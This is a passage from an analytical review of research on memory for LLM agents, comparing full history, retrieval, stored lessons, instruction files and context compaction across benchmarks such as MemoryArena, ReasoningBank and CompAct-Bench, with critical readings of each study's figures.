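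The success rates for shopping and travel are too close to zero to separate the methods, so partial scores are more informative. With full history, GPT-5.1-mini bought the right product 58% of the time, compared with 52–56% for the retrieval systems and 27–50% for the memory agents. In travel, partial credit reflects the share of constraints that a plan satisfies. Full history scored 52%, the retrieval systems 45–51% and the memory agents 0–35%. These tasks need exact details such as a price or a product feature, and a system that returns the original text is more likely to preserve those details than one that rewrites it.

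The pattern held when He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With full history it satisfied 89% of the travel constraints, compared with 42% for embedding search, 47% for MemoRAG, 15% for Letta and 12% for Mem0-g. It still completed no trips correctly. In web search the order reversed again, and full history scored 6% while MemoRAG scored 35%.

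MemoryArena's tables include no scores for agents without memory, so they do not show the memory gap or the exact share of it that each memory system recovered. Where full history scored highest, that share is at most the system's score divided by the full-history score, because a memoryless agent cannot score below zero and any score above zero would lower the share. For Sonnet 4.6 in travel, Letta recovered at most 15/89 of the gap, or 17%, and MemoRAG at most 53%.

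### Why the agents fail at later steps

He et al. also measured how often agents got each successive subtask right. The success rate fell over later subtasks for every method. In web search, it fell fastest with full history. In travel and formal reasoning, which require exact details from earlier sessions, it fell more slowly with retrieval than with memory agents.

Factors other than memory also contribute to the decline. Later subtasks can be harder, since a search with ten conditions can go wrong in more ways than a search with one. The tasks also differ in length, so only the longest ones contribute to the results at the greatest depths. A memoryless agent would also do worse on harder subtasks, and subtracting its decline from the total would show how much is due to memory.

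A second analysis comes closer to isolating the dependence on earlier results. It sorts the constraints in group travel by how many links separate them from the information they depend on. If Emma wants to stay at Eric's hotel, and Eric chose his hotel by comparing it with Jennifer's, Emma's request depends on both choices. With full history, the pass rate fell from 48% at zero links to 29%, 21%, 18% and 15% at one, two, three and four links. Each figure counts only cases in which the agent had satisfied the earlier constraints. The complete record was in its context throughout, so the agent failed to use information that was available to it.

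To explain why external memory does not reliably beat full history, He and colleagues propose two mismatches. The first is in representation, since the full history is a consistent record in the original words, while a memory system returns compressed or reordered fragments that may be harder for the model to reason from. The second is in training. The agent and the memory system were not trained to work together, so the agent writes poor queries and uses the results poorly.

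Their case studies fit both explanations. In the soundbar task, BM25 returned the compatibility rules but not the purchase record, and the agent bought the wrong mount. In one travel task, Letta's summary omitted the date and departure city, so the agent searched for flights from New York in March 2026 for a trip that started in St. Petersburg in March 2022. In another, Letta succeeded with a note of about 3,000 characters that contained the relevant price, while the full-history agent missed that price in 20,000 characters. These examples show that the mismatches occur, but not how much of the overall result they account for. Testing the second explanation would require an agent trained together with its memory system.

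To test almost perfect retrieval, He and colleagues gave the full-history agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to proceed. Its success rate rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. The agent still failed most tasks, so better memory alone would not be enough.

This experiment also shows that an agent can do better with BM25 retrieval than with the full history in its context. A full-history agent normally sees its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones, but He and colleagues supplied correct answers. The agent still solved only 11% of the web searches. The BM25 agent solved 28% without that help, though it also didn't have the long record in its context.

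### How a memoryless agent might do

The design of MemoryArena gives some idea of how a memoryless agent would score, and the answer differs by domain.

In the shopping tasks, the agent chooses each product from five options, three of which are compatible with its earlier purchases. The correct choice is the compatible product with the highest rating, the highest price or the lowest price, depending on the instructions. An agent that compared all five products carefully but didn't remember what it had bought would choose the best of the five on rating or price. If rating and price are unrelated to compatibility, this product would be compatible three times in five, and whenever it was compatible it would also be the correct choice. The agent would also get the first purchase right, since nothing comes before it. On average it would buy (1 + 5 × 0.6)/6 = 67% of the products correctly and complete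 0.6⁵ = 8% of the bundles.

With its full history, GPT-5.1-mini got 58% of the products right and completed 1% of the bundles. By this estimate, a careful shopper with no memory would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the products right with full history, only 12 points above the estimate. In one case study, GPT-5-mini was supposed to buy the cheapest suitable moisturiser but bought the first plausible one for $19.99, when another cost $13.45. The shopping scores therefore depend in large part on whether an agent compares products.

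In web search, an agent without memory could even outscore one with memory. The last session repeats the user's complete question, so a memoryless agent could still attempt it. He and colleagues removed every question that an agent had answered in a single interaction, which lowers a memoryless agent's score, but an agent that fails a question once may still succeed on another try. Memory can also keep an agent committed to a wrong early guess. In one example, the first session asks only for a person who took a bachelor's degree at one university and postgraduate degrees at another. The agent named Barack Obama, checked the later conditions against him, and gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence. An agent reading the whole question for the first time would have had no reason to start with Obama. With full history, the score in this domain was only 6%, so a memoryless agent could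 match it without doing very well.

Formal reasoning probably falls in between. The agent receives the definitions and background again, and it could prove an earlier lemma again if it no longer had the result. This would use more tokens and add chances for error.

Memory should matter most in group travel, because new travellers follow the first traveller's itinerary by default and an agent without memory wouldn't know that itinerary. No agent completed a trip, so the gap in completed trips is zero. A gap would appear only in the partial scores, where Sonnet 4.6's 89% leaves plenty of room for one.

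### A survey's figure for MemoryArena

Du's survey cites MemoryArena for task completion rates of over 80% with active memory and roughly 45% with a long context alone. It also states that models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena.

The version of the MemoryArena paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, does not support either claim. In its main results, overall success was 16% with full history, 12–15% with memory agents and 17–23% with retrieval. The appendices add the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with dependency distance and with correct answers supplied, and none of them shows a fall from 80% to 45%. The closest figures show a difference in the opposite direction. In shopping, Sonnet 4.6 bought 79% of the products correctly with its full history and 48% with Letta. Du's survey dates from March 2026 and may draw on an earlier draft, but the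 published tables are the better source for citing a memory effect from MemoryArena.

### When the record is out of date

Old information can also be wrong by the time the agent needs it. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 161 tasks in which a simulated customer returns to the same assistant over several sessions, for example to make a reservation or place an order. Between sessions, the customer may change their mind, leave a task unfinished or refer vaguely to something from weeks ago. The assistant can search a database of past sessions. It also keeps the most recent text of the current conversation word for word, up to 80% of its context budget, and a summary of anything older.

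A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state, the reply satisfies the customer, and the assistant called the right tools in the right order. Merin and colleagues ran each task three times with five models. The strongest, Gemma4-31B, succeeded at least once on 78.3% of the tasks and all three times on 47.8%. For the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B, the figures were 67.7% and 32.9%.

In most failures, the assistant did not call a tool it should have called. The large majority of the ten most often skipped tools look up or verify information, such as the customer's membership status. Merin and colleagues conclude that the models treated old records of the customer's situation as current. The scoring may exaggerate the harm, since an assistant that skips a check fails even if the old information is correct and the customer gets the right booking. But an assistant that skips the check will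 eventually act on an expired membership.

The main results do not include an assistant without memory. Such an assistant would have no old membership status to rely on, so it might look up the current one more often. But it would not know which table a customer meant by "the same table as last time". The net effect would depend on how many tasks refer to earlier sessions and how many only require checking current information.

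## Experience carried between separate tasks

An agent can also remember things that a later task doesn't strictly require. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The heating command works only while the agent is holding the egg. An agent that learned this rule by heating a tomato in an earlier task can get it right the first time, but an agent without memory can still learn it by trial and error. The performance gap should therefore be smaller here than on tasks that depend on an earlier session, and much of the benefit of memory should come from wasting fewer steps.

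Fair comparisons are harder when an agent carries experience between tasks. The agent has to work on other tasks before it has any lessons to remember, and the memoryless agent often gets no such practice. Experimenters may also tell the agent with memory which attempts succeeded, or let it retry the same task, and either can raise a score even without memory.

### Early systems

Generative Agents (2023) simulated a town of 25 characters. Each character stored its observations with a time and an importance score, and periodically drew broader reflections from them. According to Du, characters without the reflection step became repetitive within 48 simulated hours. These characters presumably still had their stored observations, so they weren't memoryless.

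Reflexion (2023) has an agent write a critique of an attempt and read it before trying again. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The 11-point gain probably comes from both the critique and the chance to try again. ExpeL (2024) abstracts further, storing general rules that a model draws from many past attempts.

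Voyager plays Minecraft by writing short programs. It saves working programs in a skill library and retrieves them for later tasks. The results in *Voyager* (2023) contradict Du's survey, which credits this library with a 15.3-fold speedup. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without skill library | Voyager |
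|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102 (one run in three) |

The factor of 15.3 is Voyager's lead over AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and comes from dividing 92 by 6 (before rounding). AutoGPT also lacked Voyager's method of choosing its next goal and its check on whether a task had succeeded. Removing only the skill library raised the count for wooden tools from 6 to 7, and the version without the library reached stone tools slightly sooner. Each agent had only three runs, so the differences between the two versions of Voyager are unreliable. Other parts of the system mattered more. Voyager discovered 93% fewer items when it pursued goals in a random order, and 73% fewer when it no longer checked its own success.

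A second experiment better isolates the library's effect. The experimenters moved each agent to a new world, emptied its inventory and set it four new tasks, so only the library remained from earlier play. Voyager completed all 12 runs in about 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it completed 11 of 12 in about 30 rounds. AutoGPT completed none of its 12 runs alone and four with Voyager's library. The stored skills therefore reduced the rounds Voyager needed by about a third and let AutoGPT, a weaker agent, finish some tasks it otherwise couldn't.

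### Lessons from a stream of tasks

Later systems store lessons in ordinary language. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) belongs to this line of work, which tries to improve a model by changing its context rather than its weights. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared such a system with an agent that had no memory.

Ouyang and colleagues' agent works through a list of tasks in order, starting with an empty memory. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent writes several short lessons from it. Lessons from failed attempts usually describe a mistake to avoid. Before the next task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. The researchers also tested Synapse, which stores records of successful attempts, and AWM, which turns successful attempts into reusable workflows.

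The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites. This experiment used about 680 of those tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix 500 real software problems.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank | Memory gap (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 8.3 |
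| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 7.2 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | – | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | – | 57.4 | 3.4 |

The gaps are modest but consistent. The smallest, 3.4 points on 500 tasks, could be chance. A third benchmark, Mind2Web, counts a task as a success only if every step is right. On its easiest split, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 3.3% to 4.8%. Ouyang and colleagues did not test an agent with its full history, so it is unknown how much of that agent's performance ReasoningBank recovers.

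This comparison is fairer than most in this area because both agents attempt the same tasks and neither learns the true results. The judging model was right about only 72.7% of attempts on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates, so the agent with memory does not seem to need accurate feedback. However, it uses extra model calls to judge its attempts and write lessons. The averages include the first tasks, when the memory was nearly empty, so they may understate the benefit of a full memory.

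Ouyang and colleagues also report higher scores for a version that makes five attempts at each task and compares them to write better lessons. To isolate the effect of memory, they gave the memoryless agent five attempts as well. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with it on a single attempt. Taking the best of five attempts, it scored 42.2% and 55.1%. The memory gap grew slightly, from 10.7 to 12.9 points. Comparing five attempts with memory to one attempt without it would have overstated the gap at 16.1 points, because 3.2 of those points came from the extra attempts alone.

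Gemini 2.5 Flash also took fewer steps per WebArena task with ReasoningBank's memory, 8.3 compared with 9.7 without it. The largest savings came in successful runs, which suggests that the agent wasn't just giving up earlier. Successful shopping tasks took an average of 4.7 steps with memory and 6.8 without.

The same system did worse than a full history in MemoryArena, where later tasks need exact results from earlier ones, such as which soundbar the agent bought. General lessons about how to shop don't include those details.

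### Stored records and stored rules

Synapse's records of past attempts helped agents much less than ReasoningBank's lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) found nearly the reverse, that agents did better with records of past attempts than with rules drawn from them.

The experimenters used ALFWorld, WebShop (finding and buying a product that fits a description) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments in a text environment), with three open-weight models. Each agent practised for ten rounds, working on 50 training tasks and updating its memory in each round. The experimenters then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not practised: 134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

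The agent without memory is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent with stored records retrieves up to five past attempts at similar tasks, including the actions, observations and results. The agent with stored rules retrieves advice that a model wrote from past attempts. Another agent uses both records and rules. The last column shows a method Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, which stores only records and writes new rules for each task. Each score is the percentage of test tasks completed after the tenth round.

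| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | Stored records | Stored rules | Both | Rules rebuilt for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
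| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| **Average** | **40.6** | **52.9** | **45.0** | **53.5** | **49.0** | **49.3** | **59.9** |

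Stored records raised scores by an average of 12.9 points over no memory, and rebuilt rules raised them by 19.2. If the agent with stored records is used as a rough substitute for the full-history condition, stored rules recovered about 65% of the memory gap and rebuilt rules about 150%. The substitute is rough because that agent sees at most five of its past attempts.

Despite the paper's title, memory usually helped. Wang and colleagues tested seven memory methods in nine settings, and agents did worse than they did without memory in only five of the 63 comparisons. The phrase "more memory" in the title fits the comparison between records alone, which averaged 53.5%, and records with rules, which averaged 49.3%. The effect of adding stored rules to the records varied widely by model, lowering Llama's score by about 10 points and Qwen's by about 5 but raising Gemma's by about 2. Llama was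 the weakest of the three models without memory, so a weaker model may write worse rules or have more trouble ignoring bad ones.

The agents with memory had practised on 500 training runs per benchmark and had records of which attempts succeeded, while the memoryless agent had neither. The test tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. ScienceWorld has 30 types of task, and the experimenters chose five training tasks and two test tasks from each. The 12.9-point gap therefore measures the benefit of remembering practice on very similar tasks with correct feedback. Extra attempts at the test tasks do not explain the gap, because the memory was frozen during testing and every agent had the same 50-step limit. The agents with memory all practised on the same tasks, so comparing records with rules is fairer than comparing either with no memory.

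Several differences could explain why Ouyang and colleagues got the opposite ranking. Synapse stores only successes, while Wang and colleagues' agents also kept records of failures. Ouyang and colleagues' agents went through their tasks once, so bad lessons had less time to accumulate. Those agents also used stronger commercial models, and their lessons were deliberately general. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

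Before each task, the Anti-Persistence agent either reads the retrieved records directly or has a model turn them into advice, which can be a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent mostly picks whichever option worked best on similar tasks during practice, and it discards the advice after the task. This resembles the theoretical case in which the writer of a summary knows the question in advance. If the task is to heat an egg, the model can limit its advice to heating and carrying, whereas the writer of a rule for all future tasks has to guess what they will need.

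The size of its lead is less certain than the table suggests. The method has several adjustable settings, and the defaults beat all the alternatives in every test. One setting controls how quickly older results lose weight when the agent chooses among its options. Changing it from 0.998 to 0.990 lowered Qwen's score from 96.0% to 87.3% in ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 44.7% in WebShop, below the 50.7% for stored records. Sharp peaks at the defaults could be a sign that Wang and colleagues chose those values using the test tasks. They mention a separate validation set for only one setting.

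### How a wrong rule reproduces itself

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of stored rules to what they call *error reproduction*. Suppose an agent has stored the bad rule "search every cabinet before using the microwave". In a later task it opens three empty cabinets, then heats the egg and succeeds. The search is now recorded as part of a successful run. When a model next draws lessons from successful runs, it treats the search as part of what made the run succeed and writes a new rule recommending it. Deleting the first rule then removes neither the record nor the second rule.

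This goes beyond an agent repeatedly following the same bad rule, because the error returns in a rule that someone checking the memory might mistake for independent evidence. It also limits what pruning can achieve. AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the rules with the worst results, averaged 46.7% in the same experiment, slightly below the 49.0% for unpruned stored rules. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes its rules differently, so the comparison doesn't test pruning alone. Rebuilding the rules for each task doesn't fully prevent error reproduction either, since the old records still contain the unnecessary search.

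To check whether errors in old rules were reproduced in new ones, Wang and colleagues traced which earlier rules had been in the agent's context when it produced the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than runs that did not. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 points, for Llama in ALFWorld. But rules about hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if they were all correct, because agents retrieve them for hard tasks, where they often fail, and the rules descended from them tend to concern hard tasks too. Wang and colleagues accept that their audit cannot establish a cause.

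There is stronger evidence that storing rules does harm, whatever the mechanism. In one experiment, both versions of the agent wrote rules for the current task, but one discarded them afterwards and the other stored them for later use. The version that discarded its rules did better in all four settings.

| Model and benchmark | Rules discarded | Rules stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
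| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |

Even rules that look correct can lower an agent's score. In another test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 screened new rules before they entered memory, which raised the score of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the experimenters gave the screened rules to the Anti-Persistence agent as a permanent addition, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. That set of rules never changed, so the drop could not have come from stored rules producing new ones. The permanent rules may have suited a given task less well than the advice the agent wrote for it, or they may have crowded out that advice.

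A small experiment suggests that a single wrong rule does little immediate damage. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. It completed 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The gap between no rules and wrong rules is about one task. The model may have stopped following the wrong rules when they didn't work, or the rules may have applied mostly to tasks it would have failed anyway.

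The worst result in the study is much harder to explain by one bad tip. With ExpeL, Llama completed 7.2% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 29.3% when it had no memory. The same method raised Qwen's score from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma's from 72.7% to 96.7%. Stored rules can clearly help with these household tasks, so the problem was probably the rules Llama wrote or how it used them. Wang and colleagues do not trace the cause, but a related result from ScienceWorld may help explain it. With both records and rules, Llama completed 7.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks and made only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 20.0% and 5.25 calls with records alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents with both may have stopped too early. Memory that makes an agent stop early can hurt it on nearly every task, including those it could have solved without help.

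### Reminders during a task

An agent may also ignore information that is still in its context. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tried to prevent this with a second agent that watches the first. After every step, the watching agent reads the last eight messages and updates its notes on requirements, facts about the environment and failed attempts. It then sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent working alone paid compensation based on the claim, while the agent with reminders relied on the records.

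This memory covers a single task, and the working agent always has its ordinary context, so the experiment measures what reminders add to an agent that already has a record of its work. The agents worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench, in which they serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the reminders.

| Benchmark | Working agent | Alone (%) | With reminders (%) | Extra tasks completed |
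|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 2 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 19 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 7 |

The larger gains for Sonnet reflect both memory and help from a stronger model, Opus. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone scored 66.2%, higher than Sonnet with Opus monitoring every step. When Opus wrote reminders for Opus, so that neither model was stronger, the gains were only about 2.5 points on each benchmark and could be due to chance.

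Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which Opus kept no notes and advised Sonnet from the last eight messages. It scored 60.8% on τ²-Bench. The version with notes scored 61.2% in the same set of tests and 61.8% in the main results, so at least 85% of the gain remained without a lasting memory. The differences were larger within individual customer types. With notes, the airline score rose from 62% to 78%, but the telecom score was 57.9%, compared with 66.7% without them. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights each customer type equally, and by that measure the notes add 3.3 points. That average gives the 50 airline tasks as much influence as the 114 telecom tasks, and each task was run only once.

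Sonnet scored 58.6% when it was sent all the notes at every step, less than it scored with selected reminders. As with Wang and colleagues' stored rules, an agent can have useful information in memory and still do worse because it also has to read everything else stored there.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for running tests and the project's conventions. Developers may write it themselves or have an agent generate it. It is a simple kind of persistent memory and, unlike the notes agents keep during long runs, it normally exists before the task begins.

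Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether these files help. They tested four coding agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems from well-known Python projects that had no instruction files. CTXBENCH, which the team built, has 138 problems from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each problem once with no file, once with a file it had generated and, on CTXBENCH, once with the developers' file.

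Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on CTXBENCH, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21), but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files also increased the cost of a task by 20–23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

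The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But the overviews in the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Agents could already learn the layout by listing the folders, so the overviews added little new information.

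Theory predicts roughly this result when the environment shows the agent what it needs. Even the agent with no instruction file had the entire codebase and a description of the task, so it lacked very little. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project. Their study might miss the value of some of those instructions, because it counts a task as solved when the tests pass. For example, a request to leave the subscriptions code on the old payment library affects the result only if a test checks it. Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that models know Python well from training, and that the files might matter more for less common languages.

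*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Each agent attempted every task three times with no instructions, three times with the instruction file in the prompt, and three times with a set of reference pages it could consult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs in these conditions, in that order, and GPT-5.5 completed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With only 15 to 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed a true 30-point difference almost half the time, so on its own it is weak evidence that the files do nothing.

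Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four tests, where one missing fact might have made the difference. In one, the agent wrote an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it retried requests after a login had expired, although the task called for renewing the login before it expired. The agents had the information they needed but used it poorly, which an instruction file would not have corrected.

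One project, a compiler called opshin, had a file with a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, which the agent could not easily learn from the code. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average attempt time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. GPT-5.5 showed no such saving, and the pattern may not hold up because Khatri noticed it only after the experiment, in five tasks. Still, this is the kind of benefit to expect from memory when each task can be solved on its own, since an agent without the warning can learn how slow the tests are only by waiting for them.

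## Cutting the context in the middle of a task

Many harnesses summarize an agent's history well before the context window is full, because long contexts cost more and models use them less accurately. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating a token on rented processors costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000, depending on the model.

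Two studies seem to disagree about how much performance agents lose this way. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and cut its history to a tenth partway through. The agent then completed only 56.7% of the tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents work for hours on much longer tasks. Two of the models they tested scored about the same whether the harness compacted the history once or twice per run or many times.

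### A cut to one tenth

CompAct-Bench has 200 tasks of three kinds. In the 79 search tasks, the agent looks for an obscure fact on the web. The 96 coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. The 25 workspace tasks come from an internal test set and involve files and office tools.

For each task, Chen and colleagues took one successful run as a reference and cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. A model then compressed the history to about 10% of its length, revising its summary up to 30 times to reach the target. A new agent received the summary and the original instructions, word for word, and continued from the state that the reference run had reached. It could take only as many actions as the reference run had left.

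Twelve models wrote summaries, but Claude Opus 4.8 always did the remaining work on the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex always did it on the workspace tasks. Differences between the twelve scores therefore reflect the summaries. Claude Opus 5's summaries led to the highest overall success rate, 68.5%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash's at 65.5%. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's led to the lowest, 46.0%.

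The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the twelve summary writers.

| Task type | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Workspace | 27.1 | 41.7 | 26.0 |

Models scored lower in search and higher in coding when the context was cut later. Both trends held for most of the twelve models, and all twelve did best in coding at the latest cut. The rise and fall in workspace scores may be due to chance, because each cut had only eight or nine tasks. Each task appears at only one cut, so comparisons between cuts also compare different tasks, although Chen and colleagues balanced the tasks by length.

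Chen and colleagues report that three separate agents continued from each summary and that they averaged the results. Averaging three runs should often produce scores that include thirds of a task, but for eleven of the twelve models every published score corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The scores may therefore come from a single run per summary, which would make small differences between models unreliable.

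### Where the agent's progress is stored

Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with no history, which makes it possible to estimate the share recovered. In one condition, the agent received only the original task, but the repository still contained the edits from before the cut. In a harsher condition, they also reset the files. The search tasks have only one no-history condition because the agent doesn't change anything on the web.

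The last row for each task type treats full history as 100%, since the agent had solved every task in all three of its earlier attempts. For coding with a cut at 75%, the calculation is

$$\frac{86.1 - 71.9}{100 - 71.9} = \frac{14.2}{28.1} \approx 51\%$$

| Condition | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no history, files reset | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding, no history, files kept | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
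| Coding, summary, files kept | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| *Coding, share recovered* | *−8%* | *35%* | *51%* |
| Search, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| *Search, share recovered* | *36%* | *32%* | *29%* |

At the earliest cut, the coding agent did no better with a summary than without one. The difference of −2.7 points is less than one of the 33 tasks, so the −8% is not evidence that the summary did harm. There was little to summarize, because the agent had usually only read code by then. Its history averaged only about 2,300 tokens, which left room for a summary of about 230 tokens.

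At the later cuts, the summary added about 14 points, but some of that gain may not have come from the summary's description of the work. The agent with a summary also received a message telling it that the repository already contained earlier work and that it should not start over. The agent without history apparently received only the original task, so it may have mistaken half-finished code for the starting point. Giving that agent the same message would show how much of the gain the message alone accounts for.

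The rise in coding scores probably comes more from edits already in the repository than from the summaries. Among tasks where the agent had edited a file before the cut, 86.9% succeeded afterwards, compared with 53.0% of the others. The share of tasks with an edit grew from 30% at the earliest cut to 88% at the latest. At the earliest cut, tasks with an edit succeeded 89.2% of the time and tasks without one 53.1%. If those two rates had stayed fixed as the share grew, the average would have risen from 64% to 85%, close to the 86.1% that Chen and colleagues found at the latest cut. Tasks in which the agent starts editing early may also be easier, which would exaggerate the effect of the edit. Whether the agent had already run tests made little difference (86.5% with tests and 87.2% without).

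In search, unlike coding, the agent's findings exist only in its context, so a reset erases the candidates it has ruled out and any promising ones it has found. The summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut, nearly twice its largest gain in coding.

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling search scores to this growing dependence on the context. But scores also fell at later cuts for the agent without any history, by 19.5 points compared with 18.3 for the agent with a summary. Both agents had fewer actions left at later cuts, which alone could explain the decline. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because, among tasks cut at the same stage, those with more actions left did not succeed significantly more often. However, those tasks had more actions left because they had taken longer in the first place, so they were probably harder.

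The limit on actions matters even more for the agent with reset files. This agent had to start each task from scratch, which it had already done successfully three times. After the latest cut, it had to do the whole task with about a quarter of the actions that the reference run had used. Its score of 15.6% therefore mainly reflects how tight the limit was. The difference between 15.6% and 71.9% measures how much work the files saved, which an agent could redo with enough actions.

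### How well a full-history agent would do

Treating full history as 100% makes the summaries look worse than they are, partly because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent had solved three times in a row. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will do that about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), so some such tasks will have passed the screening. On a fourth attempt, the agent would still fail these tasks one time in five, even with a perfect memory.

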